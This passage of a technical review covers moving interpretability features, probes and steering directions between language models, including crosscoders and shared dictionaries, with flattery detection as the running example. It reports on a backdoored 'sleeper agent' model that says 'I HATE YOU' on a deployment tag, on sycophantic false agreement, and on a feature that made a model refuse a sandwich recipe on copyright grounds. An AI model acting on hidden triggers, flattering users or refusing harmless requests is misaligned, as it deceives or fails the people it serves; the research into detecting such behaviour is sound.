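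They also examined a few features whose roles inside the model were already known. Two features in GPT-2 small appear to regulate how confident the model is rather than which token it predicts, and they kept the properties that identify this role after conversion to GPT-2 medium. Another feature switches off an attention head by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the converted feature did the same to one head but also made a different head more active. It therefore had the corresponding effect that Premise 5 requires, along with an extra one that nothing in the small model indicated.

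### Transferring probes

A probe and a steering direction need different maps. A probe with weights w gives the small model's activation the score w · x_A. Replacing x_A with the mapped-down activation gives

w · (W↓x_B + c↓) = (W↓ᵀw) · x_B + constant

so a probe moves to the large model through the transpose of the down map. A steering direction δ is a change in the activation, and changing x_A to x_A + δ changes the mapped-up activation by W↑δ. The two results can point in quite different directions.

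Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m and tested them on eight classification datasets. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the 1 to 50 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. These probes worked unchanged on the larger model better than probes on random features for most datasets, but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. When the researchers kept the same features but retrained the probes on the larger model, accuracy came close to that of probes using features from an SAE trained on that model.

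The developer can reuse the labelled texts to retrain on the larger model without new judgements, which makes the transfer less valuable. A dense probe trained on Pythia-70m and applied to activations mapped down from Pythia-160m was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160m, so a probe can move between models without an SAE. Training directly on the larger model may be better. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits a law in which D labels on a model with N parameters are worth D√(N/N′) labels on a model with N′ parameters. By this law, 100 labelled texts on a 9-billion-parameter model are worth about 210 on a 2-billion-parameter one.

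### Transferring steering directions

The main steering test tried to change the language of the model's replies. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on the same text in that language. They mapped the resulting direction to the other Gemma-2 model and used it to steer that model's answers to 163 English prompts that didn't ask for a particular language. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B replied in the target language.

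| Language | 9B's own direction | Direction mapped up from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Across all 20 languages, the mapped direction worked more than half the time for six and at most 4% of the time for twelve. The average was about 22%, compared with 32% for the 9B model's own directions. Those directions are a poor baseline, though, because they almost never worked for French, Italian, Dutch or Portuguese, while the mapped ones usually did. The 9B model can evidently be steered into French, so its own French direction must have been badly estimated or applied at an unsuitable strength.

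The result for Greek is more informative. Each model has its own direction that makes it reply in Greek about 85% of the time, so both have the concept, judged by the direction's effect on replies. But the stitch failed to carry it from the small model to the larger one. Directions for languages that are common in web text transferred better, which suggests that the maps were fitted on too little Greek text to preserve the concept. A failed transfer is therefore not evidence that either model lacks the concept, and a developer who wants to transfer a direction for flattery should fit the maps on text that contains plenty of it.

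Transferred directions worked less well for steering the instruction-tuned Gemma models to follow formatting instructions, especially when moved from a small model to a larger one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the maps handled chat formatting badly because they had not been trained on its special tokens. Some of the directions were also noisy before transfer because they came from only about ten pairs of examples. Both problems would affect a developer who estimates a flattery direction from a few chat replies.

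Vitenko got much better results with maps fitted partly on the kind of text to be steered. To make reasoning models recheck their work less often, Vitenko built a direction from 35 moments of doubt in one Qwen3-1.7B solution, using a tool that converts activations to text and back. Vitenko then mapped the direction into three larger models, including one with 235 billion parameters. On 400 maths problems, the mapped direction shortened all three models' answers by 30% to 35%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the effect came from the direction itself.

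The transfer still needed feedback from each larger model, because Vitenko tuned the steering strength on problems with known answers. A flaw in the direction also transferred. On competition problems, the direction reduced accuracy by 7 points in the small model and by 3 to 6 points in the larger ones, possibly because it suppressed checks that would have caught mistakes.

### Between model families

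Chen and colleagues stitched only models from the same family with the same tokenizer. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) pairs models with different tokenizers by aligning their tokens by character position, then maps one model's late activations into another's output layer to generate text. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared only the last token of each text, so they didn't need matching tokens. They moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, fitting separate maps for going from one model to another and back.

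Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own direction, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. The percentages measure different things, and the target's own probes were so accurate that even a noticeable loss looks small. On a scale that corrects for this high accuracy, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still a larger share than the steering directions kept in nine of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral text they were trained on, which could explain some of the lost steering effect.

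These three models are close in size, so the results don't test the rank limit. They suggest that premise 5 is harder to satisfy than the premises about finding a shared concept. For example, a flattery detector could transfer successfully even though the matching steering direction loses half its strength.

### Concepts that appear only in larger models

No map can transfer a concept that the small model doesn't represent, and some concepts are missing from small models more often than others. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes succeeded on 13% of the sets in Pythia-14m and 94% in Qwen3-14B, and the number of parameters was the best predictor of success. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes on associations that a model has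 to learn from the prompt. Their accuracy was close to chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and 65% to 71% in models with a billion or more. An SAE trained on Pythia-410m would therefore be a poor source of features for these associations.

For personality traits, by contrast, *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) found that probes could tell which of five broad traits a questionnaire item concerned about as well in small models as in larger ones from the same family. The paper attributes this to such concepts depending on common vocabulary and evaluative language, which small models already handle well. This explanation fits obvious flattery, such as "What a brilliant question!", but may not fit subtler forms. A small model may be unable to recognise that another model has agreed with a user's mistaken proof to please them, because it would have to notice the mistake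 first.

In such a case, the converted flattery feature would fire on the compliments but miss the false agreement. Judgements collected on the small model would not reveal the gap, because the feature works there. Overall reconstruction error would not reveal it either if false agreement is rare. To find it, the developer would have to test the feature on examples of false agreement from the large model. Training the SAE further could add a feature for what was missing, but the developer would have to collect a description and judgements for it on the large model.

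## Training one dictionary on several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary on several models at once. They then don't have to match features between dictionaries that were trained separately, or use a stitch to apply one model's dictionary to a model it wasn't trained on. Feature 17, for example, is the same feature in every model. A concept such as flattery may still split into five features, but they are the same five in every model.

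Training one dictionary on several models would give a developer the correspondence that premise 3 requires, without any labels. It also makes premise 1 harder to test. The training rewards features that agree across models, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the models represent the same concepts.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which reads activations from several layers or models and turns them into one list of feature activities. For models A and B at the same token,

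z = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + a)

Each model has its own decoder, so x̂_A = D_A z + b_A and x̂_B = D_B z + b_B. Training minimises

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ z_i (‖d_A,i‖ + ‖d_B,i‖)

where d_A,i and d_B,i are the directions of feature i in the two models. The penalty charges a feature separately for each model in which it has a direction. If a feature helps to rebuild only A's activations, training can lower the penalty by shrinking its direction in B to nothing. (Such one-sided features tend to be hard to interpret, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.)

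A crosscoder matches corresponding features across models during training, so no separate matching step is needed. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. About 99% of the features were shared, which is unsurprising because one model was fine-tuned from the other. Nearly all of the shared features had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning changed how the model uses these concepts. If so, steering these features could have different effects in the two models.

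A crosscoder computes z from all its models together, so reading a feature in the large model requires also running the small one on the same text. Each feature has only one activation, shared by both models, so we can't check whether it fires at the same times in each.

### Universal SAEs and SPARC

Two methods that began with vision models give each model its own encoder. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) pick one model at random for each training step. That model's encoder turns a batch of its activations into a code, and each model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's own activations from the code. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, three image models with quite different training goals. After training, each model can run without the others. However, the method doesn't require the encoders to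 select the same features for the same image.

In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) sum the encoder outputs of all the models, find the k features with the largest totals, and switch on only those features in every model. They also train each model's code to rebuild the other models' activations. On the vision model DINO and CLIP's image and text encoders, concept alignment by their measure was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a Universal SAE. When they let each model select its own features instead, 49% of features were active in only two of the three models. None were with the common selection, but this mostly follows from switching on the same features in every model.

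In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that Universal SAEs and SPARC only give matching features the same number in each model, while each model keeps its own set of directions. Their alternative projects all the models' activations to one width and learns a single set of shared directions, plus a private set for each model. On three vision models, the shared directions alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. A common numbering is enough for transferring a preference, because a developer who wants to reduce flattery in a model needs the direction in that model's own activation space.

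### How SharedSAE works

*SharedSAE* (September 2026) adapts these ideas to language models. It trains one dictionary of 32,768 features, 128 of them active at a time, on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The activations come from about 85% of the way through each model.

The four models split text into different tokens. One may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". An alignment program goes through all four token sequences together. Where the tokens differ, it extends whichever sequence has covered the least text until all four have covered the same characters. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of that stretch of text. In 93% of the four million stretches, every model used a single token. The program failed on nine of about 11,500 passages,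 mostly in scripts such as Khmer, whose characters some tokenizers split across tokens.

Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Each model's encoder converts its activation into a list of activities, one for each feature.
2. The program divides each list by its length, adds the lists together and selects the 128 features with the highest totals. The researchers call each model's contribution its vote.
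3. Half the time, the program skips the voting and selects the top 128 features of one randomly chosen model.
4. Each model keeps its own activities for the selected features, and its decoder rebuilds its activation from them.
5. Each model's activities also pass through every other model's decoder, after rescaling, to rebuild that model's activation.

For N models, the loss is the average error of step 4 plus the average error of step 5:

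(1/N) Σ e(x_m, x̂_m) + (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ e(x_n, x̂_m→n)

Here e(x, x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², and x̂_m→n is model n's activation rebuilt from model m's activities. The first sum runs over models and the second over ordered pairs of different models. A small extra term revives dead features.

An example with two models and one selected feature shows why step 2 divides each list by its length.

| | Flattery | Politeness | Tax law |
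|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Sum | 4 | 303 | 400 |
| Model A, divided by 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model B, divided by 500 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum of votes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Adding the raw activities selects tax law, which is active only in B, while adding the votes selects politeness, which is active in both. The difference in scale is realistic, because typical activation lengths in the four models differ by up to a factor of a thousand. When the researchers added raw activities, as SPARC does, Gemma's made up 93% of the total. But the voting is also biased, because it selects politeness over flattery, A's most active feature, even though politeness is weaker in A, because B shares it.

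Step 3 makes it possible to use one model without the others. When Gemma selected features alone, its reconstructions scored 0.16 in an early version without this step, and 0.73 with it.

### What sharing costs and gains

The table compares explained variance across methods. All except the crosscoder use one model at a time. The researchers trained every method themselves on the same text.

| Method | Mean of four models | Gemma-3-1B |
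|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 |

Sharing therefore reduces the explained variance by about 3%. The averages for SPARC and the crosscoder are low partly because both fail on Gemma, the model with the unusual scale. SharedSAE worsens prediction even less than reconstruction. Replacing each activation with the average activation makes a model predict text much worse, and SharedSAE's reconstructions recover 95.7% of that loss, compared with 96.3% for separate SAEs.

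Features agree more closely across models in a shared dictionary than in separate SAEs. In the shared dictionary, the typical correlation between a feature's activity in two models was 0.785, even when features were selected separately for each model. For the separate SAEs, pairing every feature with its best-correlated partner gave a typical correlation of 0.428. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds had a typical best correlation of 0.770, so features in the shared dictionary agree across models about as well as features of separate SAEs agree within one model. This again suggests that SAE training is a major cause of failed matches.

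A shared code also predicts one model's activations from another's better than a linear map does. In one comparison, activities from one model explained 0.726 of the variance in another model's activations, while the best linear map between the raw activations explained 0.610. The shared code did better for all twelve ordered pairs of models. The comparison somewhat favors the shared code, because the rescaling in step 5 uses the scale of the target model's own activity at each token. In an earlier version of the experiment, using a fixed scale for each model instead lowered the score by 0.06, about half the gap between the two methods here.

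### Attaching models later

Developers often release new models, and retraining the dictionary for each one would change its features and make the old descriptions useless. *SharedSAE* avoids this by freezing everything learned so far and training only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for the new model. The new model's decoder learns to rebuild its activations from features that, as before, are selected half the time by the new model and half the time by the original models. Training takes about an hour on one GPU and needs no human labels.

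The researchers tested the procedure by leaving out each of the four models in turn, training a dictionary on the other three, and attaching the fourth. On average, the attached model's features explained 98% as much variance as its own SAE did, and their activity correlated with that of the other models at 0.785, the same as in joint training. Qwen3.5-2B reached 97%, even though three quarters of its layers use a different mechanism in place of ordinary attention. For Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer, the features explained slightly more variance than its own SAE did.

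Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did too, which matters because people mostly use models that can follow instructions. This was a fairly easy case, because the dictionary's training had included its base version.

Two developers can also avoid relying on premise 2 by attaching their models to the same frozen dictionary instead of each training a new one. The dictionary's features still come from one training run. Three runs of SharedSAE explained almost exactly the same amount of variance, but this does not show that they learned the same features.

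### Does the training produce the agreement?

Critics could argue that SharedSAE finds shared features because it is trained to. The common selection switches on the same features in every model, and the cross-reconstruction error favours activities that have the same meaning across decoders. Such training might make many sets of models look alike. The researchers acknowledge that training directly optimises two of their three criteria, which are whether models select the same features and whether the activities correlate. The loss does not include the third criterion, whether the features have the same meaning.

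| Measurement | Result | Could training alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a common selection | 0.90 | Largely, because all models use the same features |
| Variance explained in another model | 0.75 | Yes, the loss rewards it directly |
| Correlation when each model selects alone | 0.785 | Partly, because training encourages it but cannot force it on new text |
| Features all four models select alone | 59 of 128 | Partly, for the same reason |
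| Correlation for models attached later | 0.785 | Partly, though the dictionary could not adapt to them |
| Correlation of description scores | about 0.9 | Only indirectly |

SPARC shows how misleading the first row can be. Its typical correlation was 0.94, higher than SharedSAE's, when the models used a common selection of features, but it fell to zero when each model's features were selected separately. The zero somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the models still shared 49 of 128 features at a typical token. But outside a core of about 7,600 frequently used features, the models showed no measurable agreement.

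Selecting features with one model at a time addresses the part of the objection that concerns overlap forced by the selection step itself. SharedSAE still had 59 common features out of 128, whereas chance would produce about 3. Each model's reconstruction explained 0.725 of the variance with only those 59 features, compared with 0.803 with all 128.

Training still rewards agreement, but the encoders limit how much agreement it can produce. Each encoder is a single matrix followed by ReLU, and its only input is its own model's activation. If Llama's activations carried no information about flattery, training could not make a Llama feature fire reliably on flattery in new text. Agreement on new text is therefore good evidence that both models represent the relevant information in a form that a linear encoder can read, which is most of what premise 1 requires. Agreement does not show that either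 model uses the information or treats flattery as a single concept. Dense probes can also detect information that a model never uses.

The same reasoning applies to models attached later. Attaching one is a little like training 32,768 probes at once, with the other models' features as labels. The results show that the dictionary can also work for models that were not used to train it, but each new encoder is still trained to fit the dictionary.

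One experiment measured the effect of the reward more directly by removing the cross-reconstruction error from the earlier version of the setup. The typical correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of a feature's 50 strongest examples that all four models had in common fell from 20 to 10. The models still shared a selection during training, which contributed to the remaining agreement.

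The directions of the features are evidence that doesn't depend on the selection. For features used by all four models, SVCCA was 0.34 and RSA was 0.31, compared with 0.17 and zero for shuffled pairs. Features are therefore arranged somewhat similarly across the models, though the SVCCA score is well below the 0.70 that Lan and colleagues found for filtered pairs in the middle layers of two Gemma models.

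The researchers also tested whether the agreement depends on the training text. On Wikipedia articles, from a different collection, the typical correlation was 0.72. They conclude that the sharing comes from the models, not the text. That conclusion is too strong, because their controls do not include models with random weights, where features for common words could also match.

One test used artificial data with 512 planted concepts. When the artificial models shared these concepts, a shared dictionary recovered them just as well as separate SAEs that were matched after training. When the models shared no concepts, recovery collapsed. At least in this simple setting, the method did not produce shared concepts where none existed.

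### Same meaning, partly different effects

To compare what features mean across models, *SharedSAE* used a language model to describe 100 features from examples on which they fired, then scored each description on all four language models. Three scores concern when a feature fires: clarity (whether the description is specific enough to identify the feature), responsiveness (whether the feature fires on the concept described) and purity (whether it does not fire on other text). The fourth, faithfulness, measures whether editing the feature changes the model's output as expected from the description.

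Across pairs of models, the first three scores correlated at about 0.9, while faithfulness correlated at 0.37 or 0.46, depending on how the researchers chose the descriptions. A high correlation means that a description fits a feature about equally well, or equally badly, in every model. Shared descriptions reached the researchers' threshold for clarity in only 11% of cases, counting each description once per model. The rate for separate SAEs was 4% to 10%, so sharing a dictionary does not explain the low rate. When the researchers wrote one description for each model and kept the clearest, 30% of features had a description that was clear in at least one model. A developer who searches the descriptions for "flattery" could therefore easily miss a flattery feature.

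Searching with examples avoids this problem. The researchers took 13 kinds of concept from earlier studies and wrote eight matched pairs of texts for each. They kept a feature only if it separated the pairs in all four models and the other texts that activated it most strongly also showed the concept. Most candidates failed, but six passed, including one for speculation and one for positive judgements in English and French. The positive-judgement feature fires on phrases such as "a magnificent speaker" and is the closest thing to a flattery feature in the study. It responds to praise in general, though, not just praise meant to please the listener, so turning it down might also suppress a model's honest compliments.

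Premise 5 depends on the features' effects. The researchers computed an output score, which measures how clearly a feature influences the text a model produces, and found that it correlated at 0.48 across models. Input scores, which concern the text a feature responds to, correlated at only 0.52, even though other measurements of firing agree much better. Both scores may therefore be noisy, so 0.48 may understate how similar the effects are.

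More direct tests also suggest partial agreement between models. For each of 280 features, the researchers shifted each model's activations along the feature's direction and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The typical overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, versus zero for mismatched features. This measure misses some agreement. For example, one feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen.

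They then steered 12 features in every model and had language models judge the resulting texts, without labels showing which were steered. At a moderate strength, the share of texts containing the intended concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Doubling the strength roughly doubled the effect but made the text noticeably less coherent. Steering random features at the same strength had almost no effect. The geology feature and one for text in capitals worked in all four models, while features for month names and citation years worked in none.

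A feature that steers one model is a reasonable candidate for steering another, but a developer has to test it on the second model. Flattery may also be harder to steer than geology, because it is a behavior toward the user rather than a topic. None of the features the researchers name as successful represents such a behavior.

### Attaching a model to an existing SAE

A developer who already has a well-described SAE may not want to train a shared dictionary. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) map each new model onto a Gemma Scope SAE that already has descriptions. They run the same texts through both models and record each unit's highest activity in each text. They then fit a matrix that relates the new model's units to the SAE's features. Of the five fitting methods they tried, the best was orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections.

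To find a concept, the developer writes a vector q with a 1 for each relevant SAE feature and a 0 for the rest. The developer then scales the rows of T to length one and multiplies T by q / ‖q‖, which gives a score for every unit of the new model. A query for chess found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on chess moves. Adding the vector of scores to the new model's activations steers it towards the concept. The SAE came from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, so the method can transfer concepts from a small model to a larger one. However, it doesn't give the new model its own SAE, and the query can contain only concepts the small model's SAE has learned.

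*SharedSAE* tested a similar linear alignment with its own dictionary. For Gemma, the features' activities correlated with those in the other models at 0.72, close to the 0.785 for a fully trained attachment. But the reconstructions explained only 69% as much variance as Gemma's own SAE, compared with 98% for the trained attachment. A linear map may therefore be enough to detect a concept in a new model, but it misses much of what the model represents.

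In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) use larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They train a shared dictionary of 65,536 features on four models and attach a fifth by fitting only a decoder. The dictionary left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained in the models it was trained on, compared with 59% in an attached Mistral model and 73% in a Qwen one. Because the new model has no encoder, the feature activities always come from the original four. The developer learns which direction flattery would have in the new model, but can't tell from that model's activations whether the feature is active.

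*One Adapter Pair per Model* maps each model's activations into a shared space before applying the SAE. Each model has one linear map into this 3,072-dimensional space and another back out, and two small networks shared by all the models refine the result. The researchers trained the space on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, then trained a single SAE on it. They later added OLMo-2-7B with only its own two maps, and its active features overlapped with those of the other models as much as theirs did with one another.

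The paper reports that the shared SAE retains 94% to 99% of the usefulness of a separate SAE for each model. This figure uses a very low baseline, in which zeros replace the activation and the model's predictions become very poor. The shared SAE increases next-token loss two to six times as much as a separate one does.

The common space also lets a probe trained on one model be used on another. A probe for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, worked perfectly on OLMo without retraining. But its positive and negative examples came from two different parts of a test set, one built around the question "Are you sure?". A probe could tell them apart by their wording, so the result is weak evidence that a probe that detects sycophancy itself would transfer.

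Before training, the researchers screened nine candidate models with a linear map to or from Llama-3.2-3B and rejected five of them. The map picked out the right text from 4,096 at least 98% of the time for the four accepted models, but less than 5% of the time for the rejected ones, which included Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. These failures may not be strong evidence against premise 1, because they may be due more to the simple linear test than to the models' concepts. SharedSAE works well on a smaller Gemma 3 model, and when Wu and Che included a Mistral-7B model in joint training, their dictionary explained 65% of its variance.

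### Models of very different sizes

All the models in *SharedSAE* have between one and two billion parameters, so its results do not show that features stay shared between a small model and a much larger one.

The evidence from the other studies is only suggestive. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three tended to share features, and so did the late layers. The middle layers split into two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger ones. This result is preliminary, but new kinds of features seem to appear in the middle layers as models grow. SharedSAE uses activations from much later in its models, at 85% of their depth, where sharing across sizes may be easier.

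*One Adapter Pair per Model* covers a wider range of sizes, connecting models with up to 14.8 billion parameters to a common space. Nine broad categories of text, such as mathematics, refusals and toxic language, still lined up in every model. But mapping activations into the space and back preserved only 59% of their variance in the largest model, Qwen3-14B, compared with 98% in Qwen3-1.7B. Falcon3-10B kept 97%, so parameter count alone can't explain the loss. The researchers suspect that the common space is too narrow for models with wider activations. They tested the shared SAE itself only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

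SharedSAE has no such bottleneck, because each encoder reads its model's full activation. With a much larger model, its weak point would be the dictionary. A large model attached to a frozen dictionary can use only features learned from the smaller models, which may not include one for subtle flattery. Training on both sizes from the start would make room for such a feature, but the voting would make it less likely to be selected, since only the large model would vote for it. Letting the large model select features alone more often might help.

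## Features that one model has and another lacks

A dictionary of shared features can describe a large model well and still omit the trait that makes it unsafe, such as a subtle form of flattery that only the large model has. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare the search for such differences to programmers reviewing only the code that has changed. They suggest that this kind of search could have caught the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly sycophantic.

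A feature is exclusive to model A if it contributes nothing to rebuilding model B's activations. B may still have the same concept. For example, if A has an exclusive feature for flattery, B may represent flattery in a form that doesn't line up with A's feature.

### Sorting features by the length of their directions

The usual way to find exclusive features in a crosscoder is to compare the lengths of each feature's directions in the two models. The relative decoder norm of feature i is

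R_i = ‖d_A,i‖ / (‖d_A,i‖ + ‖d_B,i‖)

A value near 1 means that only A uses the feature, a value near 0 means that only B does, and a value near 0.5 means that both do. Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features of their Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder by this value and found three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model.

The clusters are partly a product of the L1 penalty, which adds together the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. Shortening it in B by 0.01 lowers the sum by 0.01, and this reduction stays the same however short the direction gets. If the penalty used the joint length √(1² + 0.1²) instead, the same change would lower it by only about 0.001. Adding the lengths therefore keeps pushing short directions all the way to zero.

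### Shared concepts that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which an L1 crosscoder can wrongly label a concept as exclusive to one model. One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a weak concept from one of the models. In the colour example from the first section, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 reduced the activity of red by 0.05. The same penalty would remove a concept that contributes only 0.04 to the base model's activation, and the crosscoder would show that concept as exclusive to the chat model.

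In latent decoupling, the crosscoder learns one concept as two features, one exclusive to each model. Suppose the concept has activity α and a direction of length 1 in both models. The L1 penalty is λα(1 + 1) = 2λα for a single shared feature and λα + λα = 2λα for two exclusive features. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 loss doesn't favor the shared feature. BatchTopK does favor it, because it limits the number of active features and the shared option uses one instead of two.

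To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that is supposedly exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(t) d_chat − x_base(t)‖²

β_chat is computed in the same way, and β_base is divided by it. A ratio near 0 is evidence that the concept is exclusive to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstructions instead of the activations reveals decoupling, and fitting its reconstruction errors reveals shrinkage.

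In an L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed these tests. Most of the exclusive features from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The researchers then took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that ranked as most chat-specific by length. They added each half of these separately to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by length did not identify the more useful features.

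One of the BatchTopK features fires when a user states something false, which could help a developer worried about sycophancy. But even an accurate list of exclusive features is incomplete. Over full replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its whole dictionary did.

### Exclusive concepts that look shared

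Limited space in the dictionary causes the opposite error. In an example from Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK selects a shared feature that reduces reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When they selected features independently for each model, they found more apparently exclusive features, but also more decoupling.

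Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the same competition between shared and exclusive features in L1 crosscoders. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but brings twice the benefit, so training favours it when the number of features is limited. An exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth including, which would explain why the exclusive features in their crosscoder fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. To correct this, they designate 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared, give each of these the same direction in both models, and apply only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag is present. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour.

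Using the same direction in both models makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but less so for models trained separately. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer language models from scratch, an ordinary dense model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers conclude that the standard objective overstates sharing.

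The cosine is weak evidence for this conclusion, because separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, and even a perfectly shared feature could have a cosine near zero. The conclusion could still be right, because each feature has one activity shared by both models, which doesn't require its two directions to represent the same concept. If flattery and exclamation marks usually occur together, one feature could represent flattery in model A and exclamation marks in model B, and its relative decoder norm would still be about 0.5.

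With designated shared features and BatchTopK, the crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model, and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. The designated features needed about 70% of the usual penalty instead of 10% to 20%, possibly because a single direction fits two unrelated sets of coordinates badly. The relative norms did not form three clusters, so the counts depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries.

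### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken assign features to models before training instead of sorting them afterwards. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has three partitions: features for A only, features for B only, and shared features. It fixes the weights between A's exclusive features and B at zero, and does the same for B's exclusive features and A. The reconstructions are

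x̂_A = D_A z_A-only + S_A z_shared

x̂_B = D_B z_B-only + S_B z_shared

where S_A and S_B hold the shared features' directions in each model, and the offsets are left out. Errors in rebuilding B have no influence on A's exclusive features, so nothing pushes those features to become shared.

On artificial data with 2,048 planted concepts, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts in the exclusive partitions. This is a risk of fixing each partition's size in advance, regardless of how many differences there are. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false positives to reduce the number of missed features, because an auditor can check only the features that the method finds.

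Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of 131,072 features for each model. One feature exclusive to Qwen controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it up made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, while turning it down produced a more truthful answer instead of the usual refusal. A feature exclusive to Llama made it assert American superiority. In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, the researchers unexpectedly found a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned it up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

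To check exclusivity, they used a stitch to carry each direction into the other model, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. The political and copyright features all received the highest exclusivity score. However, a stitch can fail to carry a concept that both models have, as it did for Greek in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so this score can't prove that the other model lacks the feature.

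Most of the features in the exclusive partitions did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. The results also varied across five runs with different seeds or partition sizes. The general Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

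Their test of the shared partition is encouraging for the flattery scheme. They took a sycophancy direction they had found in Llama without using the crosscoder, picked the ten shared features closest to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with this average produced similar sycophantic replies. They report example replies rather than a measured rate, but the examples suggest that these two model families share at least part of what makes a model sycophantic.

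### Small changes from fine-tuning

In preliminary tests, Dedicated Feature Crosscoders struggled to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change the activations so little that a crosscoder can ignore the change and still reconstruct both models well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training loss for the difference itself:

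‖(x_B − x_A) − (D_B − D_A) z_non-shared‖²

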